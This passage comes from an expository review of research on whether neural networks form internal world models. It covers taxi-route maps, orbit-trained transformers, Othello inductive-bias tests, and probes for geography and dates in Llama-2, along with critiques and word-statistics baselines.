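The signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in rides generated for the map test, where these positions accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the streets.

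Many of the network's errors are harmless because it represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. If it confuses two of these intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to correct the error. Vafa and other colleagues had found a similar grouping in a 2025 study and regarded it as a weakness. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas argue that it also protects the network from its mistakes.

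They tested their explanation by editing the activations just before illegal turns. Removing the noise among the position directions cut the total probability of illegal turns by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

Overlap between intersections does not explain every case. In 29 per cent of the illegal turns, and 49 per cent under adversarial detours, the strongest wrong intersection was almost at right angles to the true one. In these cases the true signal had become so weak that noise could favour almost any intersection.

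The detours damaged the network's position signal no more than its own turns did. But an adversarial detour almost always leads away from the destination, so repeated detours put the taxi far from its goal late in a long and improbable ride. In 10,000 rides with adversarial detours at 75 per cent of turns, the network made an illegal turn in 25.6 per cent of them and stopped in the wrong place in another 10.7 per cent.

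### Two routes to the same corner

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes led to the same intersection. In every pair, the network's activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Those failures had looked like the clearest sign of an incoherent map, because they suggested that the network did not represent the two routes as leading to the same place.

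The errors appear later, in the continuations. The researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed the compression test fell from 98 per cent when the destination was at most four moves away to 17 per cent when it was more than 60 moves away. The rate of illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand, though the researchers could still identify the shared intersection from the activations in nearly every case.

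Longer continuations involve more checks, which explains some of that fall but not all of it. The share of pairs that passed fell from 93 per cent for destinations 12 to 20 moves away to 17 per cent for the most distant ones, while the length of the typical continuation rose only from 62 to 85 moves.

A good compression score can also be misleading, because a model can produce the same wrong continuations after two routes. Early in training, one random-walk network scored 0.40 on compression although fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets. Vafa and colleagues included the distinction test partly to catch models that treat everything alike, so neither score is very informative without the other.

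### How much the reply explains

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas tried another repair, adding the direction for the correct intersection after every move. If the network failed only because it incorrectly tracked its location, a perfect repair should eliminate the failures.

| Random-walk network | Without the repair | With it | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-test rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
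| Adversarial detour rides that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression pairs that pass | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

The repair removed most of the illegal turns in the map test but left about three quarters of the detour failures. The repair may be too crude to restore the position fully, and some of the detour failures are rides that never reach the destination. Even so, the evidence that the network loses track of its position is much stronger for the strange streets than for the detour failures.

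Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a response as of early December 2026. They could fairly point out that they defined recovering the map by the routes a model accepts. The random-walk network still fails that test, whatever its activations contain, and anyone relying on it for directions would still get lost. But Vafa and colleagues also wrote that the networks break down under detours because their world models are incoherent, and the reply gives good reason to doubt that explanation for the random-walk network. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, that network contains an approximate world model that affects its behavior but doesn't fully determine it.

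The reply gives much weaker evidence of a map in the other two networks, the ones that a 1 per cent rate of detours was enough to disrupt. With the same method, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-paths network and 17.1 per cent in the noisy one. Probes for where the streets lead were right 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of the time, respectively. Both networks had a working goal compass, so they could head towards the destination without a good map.

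Despite the low figures, a linear probe on the shortest-paths network correctly identified 92 per cent of the taxi's positions, close to the 91 per cent in the original study. But when the researchers edited the activations along that probe's directions, the taxi took the turn for its new position in only about 20 per cent of cases. The network may have a poor map, or it may store a better one in a form that these edits don't affect.

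## A network trained on planetary orbits

The taxi study trained networks to produce routes and then judged them on their routes. Keyon Vafa later came to think new tasks are a better test. As Vafa (2025) points out in a thread on X, Kepler's and Newton's theories give the same predictions for planetary orbits, but Newton's laws also apply to pendulums, cannonballs and rockets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore test a network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. Any small dataset fits many different rules, so every learning system needs such a tendency. If a network relies on a model of the Othello board, for example, it should readily learn new rules that depend on the board. The test works like this:

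1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to other lists of moves.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The label of an unseen board is arbitrary, so the test doesn't count right answers. It checks whether lists that lead to the same board get the same label, and whether lists that lead to different boards often get different ones. If m(x) is the network's label for list x, and φ(x) is the board that x leads to, the two scores are:

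Same-state score = P[m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

Different-state score = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. A network that gives every input the label 0 gets a perfect first score but fails on the second.

### From orbits to forces

The main experiment used 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Positions were encoded as tokens by dividing each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, and a transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. Compared with a rule that repeats the planet's last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps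 ahead.

In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were similar.

They then tested it on gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

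F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. As a comparison, they gave a very simple method the true state at each point. It predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, and it did well.

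Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies:

| Predictions | Formula found, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Simple method given the true state | m₁m₂ / r² |
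| Network, galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas found for the network don't include the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each galaxy. But each galaxy is a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If that network followed any simple law, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the network's predictions follow no simple law than that it has a different law for each galaxy.

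The comparison with the simple method is also a little unfair, because that method was given the masses. A planet's acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², so its own mass cancels out and its orbit gives almost no information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned m₁/eʳ. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

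Missing information is unlikely to explain the poor force arrows for our solar system. The force on a planet always points straight at the sun, so its direction depends only on the positions of the two bodies. The network must have had that information, because it predicted the planet's next position extremely well. Fine-tuning on a few labels did not train it to use the information for the new task.

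### Three language models and an unlabelled column

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" without mentioning force. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

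A reader who thought of Newton's law could have filled in the whole column from one known value, because F × r² is constant on a single orbit. In the published example, the sun is at the origin and the first known outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the position (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance is about 728.3, so the constant is about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

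Vafa notes that these models had trained on text that explains Newton's laws. Their failure shows only that they did not apply the law to an unlabelled column of numbers, not that they lacked it. The test was also very small, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Some of the coverage made this small test seem more central than it was. Despite its title, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) is about small networks trained on orbits, games and positions on a line. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* said that AI models are not ready to make scientific discoveries, but a transformer trained only on coordinates is weak evidence for that. Vafa was more careful, telling MIT that the team was asking only whether AI had gotten from predictions to world models yet, not whether it can.

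### Frogs and Othello boards

The simplest domain in the study is a line with two to five positions. Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" with each move. Each network receives only these calls. All five types of network learned to predict legal moves perfectly, including on the longest line.

On lines with two or three positions, the networks also did well on the inductive-bias test, but their scores fell as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

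In Othello, each network's top-ranked move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. The table compares networks trained on Othello moves with untrained networks of the same design. The last two columns show results from a separate task, in which Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board.

| Network | Same-state score, untrained | Trained | Different-state score, untrained | Trained | Disc majority correct, untrained | Trained |
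|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained network on the inductive-bias scores. It treated identical boards alike about as often, and was worse at telling different boards apart. But Othello training raised its accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on the disc-majority task, which depends on the colour of every disc. It also helped on two other tasks about where Black's discs were. So some of what the network learned from predicting moves carried over to new questions about the board.

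Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive-bias scores transfer better to these tasks, but the study's own tables show that those networks did worse. The paper combines the two scores into one ratio, the same-state score divided by one minus the different-state score, and gives the correlations between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the tables gives the same sizes, but all three are negative.

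Most of this negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which did badly on the tasks and had a ratio of about 23, while no other network had a ratio above 5. Among the five trained networks, the correlations are still negative, at about −0.6 to −0.7, but five networks are too few to establish a trend. The study is therefore not good evidence that its scores predict which network will be more useful on a new task.

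The Othello scores also come from a very small part of the game. All the test sequences were parts of 210 openings, each ten moves long, that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues chose them so that a network couldn't do well just by recognizing that two lists contained the same moves in a different order.

### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that when networks extrapolate, they group together boards that have the same legal next moves. The transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The score was also lower for pairs with the same legal moves in every other type of network, and on the line of positions.

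Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to write out the board. Even when a Mamba network got some of the discs wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They conclude that the network often recovers just enough of the board to work out the next move.

Two boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, such as how many discs they share. The comparison doesn't control for this, so general similarity may explain some of the effect. But there is a good reason to expect grouping by legal moves. Rofin and colleagues found that training on the next move gives little direct signal about squares that don't affect it, although probes can still read those squares better than chance.

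### Unused is different from absent

Othello is the best test of whether a failure to transfer shows that a network has no world model, because researchers have already used probes and edits to show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose moves. The transformer in the inductive-bias study is a separate, larger network, and Vafa and colleagues did not publish the same probes and edits for it. But it was trained on the same kind of data, so it very likely represents the board too. If so, a network can use a model of the board to choose moves and still fail to rely on it when learning random labels from 100 examples.

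The random labels may lower the different-state score even for a network that represents the board perfectly. If the network learns a new task by weighting the squares, it will usually give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc. Weighting the squares is a sensible way to learn most rules about a board, but the test gives those two boards unrelated labels. This can't explain a low same-state score, however. If chance agreement is one half, the transformer's same-state score of 0.70 means that it gave different labels to the same board in roughly 15 per cent of pairs.

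Vafa and colleagues can reply that they set out to study how a network learns, and that a representation is of little use if the network ignores it on new tasks. This is a fair point about usefulness, but a network can fail to transfer to new tasks even if it has the representation.

### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damages what the test is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and also tried to read the force from the network without changing it. Their tests used 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in the training data.

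| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions in the input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where the activations after fine-tuning were little like the original ones. In the neurons that changed most, correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15.

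Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovas, which they had learned to predict only poorly. A linear probe read the gas's internal energy from the networks with a correlation of only about 0.2, but fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. The fine-tuned network had presumably learned much of the task from the new labels, so success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a network already had a world model either.

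Their explanation for the orbits is only partly convincing. They attribute the network's failure to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star has the mass of our sun. That is true of the experiment on our own solar system, but the network also failed on Vafa and colleagues' larger set of about 10,000 systems, whose stars had many masses.

The probe also did not fully recover Newton's law. Its estimates of the force were off by about 25 per cent on average. Symbolic regression on those estimates produced a formula with a 1/r² term, but the term was added to an extra expression instead of being multiplied by the two masses. Internò and colleagues did not test whether editing the force in the activations changed the predicted orbit, so the network may not use the force in its predictions.

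### A model of ellipses

A network might predict orbits well without using forces because it models orbits in a different way. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and varied how many past positions each transformer could use.

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the force is known, because over a short time step Δt

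r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term comes from gravity. A network limited to two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration. A network given a long history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

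The probe results matched this prediction. In transformers given two past positions, linear probes reached an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the shape of the ellipse. In transformers given 100 positions, they reached about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The transformers given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

These results suggest that Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that their network predicts orbits from forces. Liu and colleagues could read the force about that well from transformers that represented ellipses almost perfectly. A model of ellipses is still a world model of the planets' motion, though on Andreas's scale it would be an orrery rather than a simulator.

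Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every star the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the masses varied, so two positions would not have been enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did no interventions.

Liu and colleagues found a further problem in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Its 7,000 coordinate tokens began as random vectors, which carried no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. In a simpler experiment with waves, they found that doubling the number of bins required a little over twice as much data to learn an equally good map. They argue that the network could not compute gravity without an accurate map of space. But its predictions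 were far too precise to have come from such a fuzzy map alone, so its later layers probably recovered much of the spatial information missing from the token vectors.

### Training for better transfer

If the force test depends on how a network learned about orbits, changing the training should change the result. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems and then fine-tuned each on 25 known forces per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the forces point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

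A transformer trained in the ordinary way scored an average of 0.337 across 16 test orbits. A second transformer predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and was also trained on how its own activations for that planet should change from one moment to the next. It averaged 0.544. When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the first transformer's score fell to 0.271 and the second's to 0.413.

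The improvement comes from a single training run of each network and concerns only the direction of the force, which does not depend on the masses. A prediction that pointed straight from the planet to its star would score 1. The input contains both positions, so even the better network used them poorly.

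## Places and dates inside Llama-2

Few of the networks trained on board games, taxi routes or orbits had processed ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Meta's Llama-2, which was trained on ordinary text. They looked for a map of the world and a timeline of history in the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They gave each model a name or headline, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict a location or date. If A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates, the probe is the matrix of weights W that minimizes

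‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights to help prevent memorization. The table shows R² for a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model, measured on names not used to train the probe.

| Dataset | Names | Probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
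| Places in the US | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Probes scored higher on larger models for every dataset, and nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than linear ones. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a question about the location or date before the name made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recall this information whenever they process a name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

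### Coordinates or country labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could draw the map itself. Suppose the model only has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe could then calculate

latitude = Σ (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

This would put every place at the centre of its country. The model would contain a list of countries, and the probe would have learned their locations from its training labels.

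A probe that recovered only each place's country would score extremely well. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted each place's coordinates from the average for its country and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is better than any of the Llama-2 probes, so their high scores on world places cannot show that the models represent anything finer than countries.

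Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of all predictions that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the 70B model, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. For New York boroughs, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference, but a missing century is easier to fill in because the probe is still trained on the centuries on either side.

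When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe usually put its places in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents the relative positions of countries. Labels for larger regions could produce the same result, because a probe trained without France could still put it near other European countries.

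When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the Llama-2-7B probe did worse than always guessing the average position. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single direction for latitude, or for longitude, that works everywhere on Earth.

Other results suggest that the activations contain more than country labels. The US scores of 0.80 to 0.86 can't come from sorting places by country, though state labels could explain much of them. Barenholtz, who did not analyse the US places, removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a country label could predict. A new probe trained on what was left still put places within the same country in partly the right order, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23, probably because almost all the variation in its training data was between countries, so learning finer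 detail would have improved its fit only slightly.

There was no comparable result for dates. The "timeline" of historical figures in Llama-2-7B mostly sorts them into centuries. Within a century, the correlation between the predicted and actual year of death was only 0.12 for the original probe and 0.13 after the removal.

### Single neurons and causal tests

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some that tracked location and others that tracked dates across every type of name in their datasets. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, so the probe cannot have created the pattern. Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses the information, but a neuron can vary with location without affecting what the model writes.

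A later version of the paper added two small causal tests on the 7B model. In the first, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single time neuron at different values while the model predicted the decade of a famous song, film and book. Changing the neuron's value could change the prediction for all three. They compared the neuron with nine others in the same layer.

In the second test, they set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts in which each change hurt the model's predictions most. Without one of the space neurons, the model was much worse at predicting the last word of a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its previous value, assuming the loss was measured with natural logarithms, as is usual. For the other space neuron, most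 of the ten contexts were about climate.

These tests show that individual neurons affect predictions about places and dates. They are weak evidence that the model uses a map, because "Europe" is a regional label and the lists contain only the most extreme cases. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that they barely studied how the models use these representations. The models struggled to answer basic questions about spatial relations without multi-step reasoning, which made interventions harder to design.

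In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap with two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes for the coordinates of cities and then changed the activations along the probe's gradient, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello boards. The models became better at predicting a city's country when an edit moved the decoded position closer to the city's true location, and worse when an edit moved it farther away.

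So something the probe reads does influence the output. But a city's coordinates almost determine its country, so an edit towards the true coordinates may only have strengthened a country label. Moving a city within its country and checking whether the model's answers about neighbouring towns changed would have been a better test of a map. The layout in these models was also rough. Across 100 countries, the rank correlation between real distances and distances in GPT-Neo's activations averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

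*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct intervention, though on objects in a described scene rather than geography. Adding a vector for a direction such as "right" just before the model answered changed the position it gave for an object as intended in 74.3 per cent of cases. But a vector added that late might only make the word "right" more likely, without changing a representation of the scene.

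### "A literal map of the world"

Gurnee announced the results in a thread on X on 4 October 2023, writing that they had found "a literal map of the world" inside Llama-2. The blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces the thread. Tegmark presented the work as evidence that language models are not mere stochastic parrots.

Gary Marcus replied in *muddles about models*, when the announcement had more than 1.6 million views. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a correlation between activations and locations is no substitute for a map, and that the finding was not new. Texts about Texas often mention Dallas and Austin together, and texts about the Great Lakes mention Chicago and Milwaukee. He also pointed out that the published map placed some cities far out in the Atlantic, a mistake no sensible person would make.

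The cities placed in the ocean are weaker evidence than they seem, because the probe produces those positions. If the activations are consistent with a town being in either Ohio or England, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error lies between the two, in the Atlantic. This shows that the activations did not determine the town's location, but not that the model represents the town as being in the ocean.

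Marcus also quotes Ernest Davis, his co-author on an earlier book, who proposed a better test: asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the model used the decoded positions, its answer should reflect the mistake, and Davis bet heavily that it would not. He also complained that the supposed model of the world treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees with unjoined ends, but that is how the experimenters labelled the data. Chen and colleagues instead trained probes to minimize distance on a sphere, and the resulting maps looked more like a real map.

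Gurnee and Tegmark later made their claims more cautious. In the original abstract, they concluded that language models learn "literal world models", while in another version they claim only "preliminary evidence". They had originally asked whether models learn a world model, but in the abstract of the version that ICLR accepted as a poster in 2024, they ask whether models learn "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". Barenholtz quotes the 2024 version as describing the results as "the basic ingredients of a world model". It is unclear whether Marcus's reply influenced these changes.

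Later citations did not always keep the more cautious wording. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper, calls the results compelling evidence and treats the map's clear layout as a sign that the representations go beyond statistical associations. But word statistics can also produce a clear layout, so the layout can't rule out statistical associations. On LessWrong, *GPT-3.5 can play chess at the 1800 elo level* summarizes the study as arguing that language models contain a geographical model of the world.

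### Maps from word co-occurrence

Researchers had been recovering geography from word statistics for years. Barenholtz's review of this work begins with Louwerse and Zwaan, who in 2009 recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, a method that compresses counts of how often words occur in the same texts. In 2015 and 2017, two other groups predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Liétard and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were no better than Word2Vec at predicting where cities are.

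Gurnee and Tegmark discuss the last of these studies, in which Liétard and colleagues found limited geographical information in language models, but more in larger ones. Gurnee and Tegmark say they confirmed this trend with models about 100 times larger and ten times as much labelled data. But they did not test fixed word vectors on their own data, so they could not say how much information Llama-2 has beyond what those vectors contain.

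Barenholtz ran that comparison. The simplest baseline averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a name (GloVe is similar to Word2Vec). A stronger one uses Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have different vectors. Neither baseline processes the name in context. The results below are for names that all the methods cover.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
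|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Words with no obvious connection to geography carry some of this signal. GloVe vectors for places further east are more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and vectors for places further west are more similar to those for "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. "Dengue" is associated with places further south.

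For dates, the fixed article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B, so the probe results for historical figures don't show that the model has anything beyond word associations. For places, Llama-2-7B does clearly better. Barenholtz says that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates. This is true of R², but their median error is twice Pythia's 1,192 km. The comparison also unfairly favors the article vectors, because the experimenters specify which place each name refers to, while a language model has to infer it.

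Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage over averaged GloVe word vectors lies mostly in putting places in the right country, which richer word associations could also do. This is plausible for most of the difference in R². But GloVe does not account for most of the ordering within countries that remains after removing country labels. When Barenholtz also removed everything the GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some finer geographical information that the averaged vectors lack, though it could still have learned this from more complicated patterns of words.

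### What the spelling of a name gives away

A place's name also contains clues to its location before any model processes it. Garg's input-only baseline for these datasets uses sequences of two to four letters. These capture spelling patterns typical of a language and obvious hints such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County", which is how Gurnee and Tegmark presented that name.

| Dataset | Floor | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
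|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For places worldwide and in the US, predictions from spelling alone score more than half as high as the probes, but the probes close 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score. That improvement must come from knowledge the models acquired in training. The knowledge could be largely about which country or state a place is in, rather than its coordinates, because the comparison with spelling does not distinguish the two.

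For New York City, however, the 7B model's score of 0.22 is below the floor of 0.33, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Because the larger model scored better, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that the larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers in the text. Given this and the poor results on left-out boroughs, the study provides no good evidence of a city map in Llama-2.

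Scores are strongest relative to the baseline for songs, films and books, though most of the public argument was about the map. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works in either the training or the test set, so the probe couldn't learn a singer's dates from one song and apply them to another. Llama-2 itself may still infer a song's date from when the singer was active.

Barenholtz's simplest baseline, averaged GloVe vectors, scored about 0.5 on places worldwide, less than the 0.61 that Garg got from spelling. Beating those vectors is therefore an easy test for a language model, and the Wikipedia2Vec article vectors are a harder one.

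### Is a co-occurrence map still a map?

Suppose that Llama-2 did learn its geography entirely from which words occur near one another. Marcus treats this as a reason to deny that it has a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show why the two might be hard to separate. They start from the assumption that

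P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur close together, P(i) and P(j) are how common each word is, and C is a function only of d, the distance between the places the words name.

Methods such as Word2Vec compress a table of these co-occurrences into a few numbers per word. If the table depends only on distance, its main patterns are waves across the map. The largest waves vary slowly, for example from one side of the country to the other, and the smaller ones add finer detail. A linear probe can recover a coordinate by adding these waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r waves in D dimensions, the probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as about r^(−1/D). Halving that bound takes twice as many waves for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

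The proof applies to evenly spaced words in simple word-embedding models. Real places are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the expected patterns for the 48 contiguous US states numerically. They found similar patterns in word vectors and in a large language model.

The layout does not depend only on which places texts mention together. In an experiment with months, Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two different months. The word vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because the use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season. If geography works the same way, two towns that no text mentions together could still end up in the right relative positions.

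That would put the layout above a look-up table on Andreas's scale. If someone drew a map from a table of driving times, it would still be a map, even though driving times are only correlated with distance. So the fact that Llama-2's geography comes from word statistics is a poor reason to deny that it is a map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's "learned" condition doesn't exclude it either, because the input here is a name, not the co-occurrence counts from training.

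The 7B model's typical error of 758 km is a better reason for doubt, since it makes the map very rough. The failure on left-out continents is another, but it is harder to interpret, because a probe that adds up waves from one part of the world may not work in another, even if the whole layout is accurate.

The most serious doubt is whether the model uses the layout as a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural match between activations and the world is not enough for representation, because such matches are very common. The system also has to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. The activations might match the structure of language, which in turn matches the world, and the match with language might be what explains the model's success. (Williams mistakenly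 says that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the language models on places and dates, when they trained only the probes.)

Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location differs from what the surrounding words would suggest. French Guiana would be one example, because it uses the euro and has French institutions but is in South America. If a model's internal map put it near Brazil and the model used that position to answer new questions about distance, word associations with France could not explain the result. The published probe scores are averages over tens of thousands of places, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

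### Asking newer models where things are

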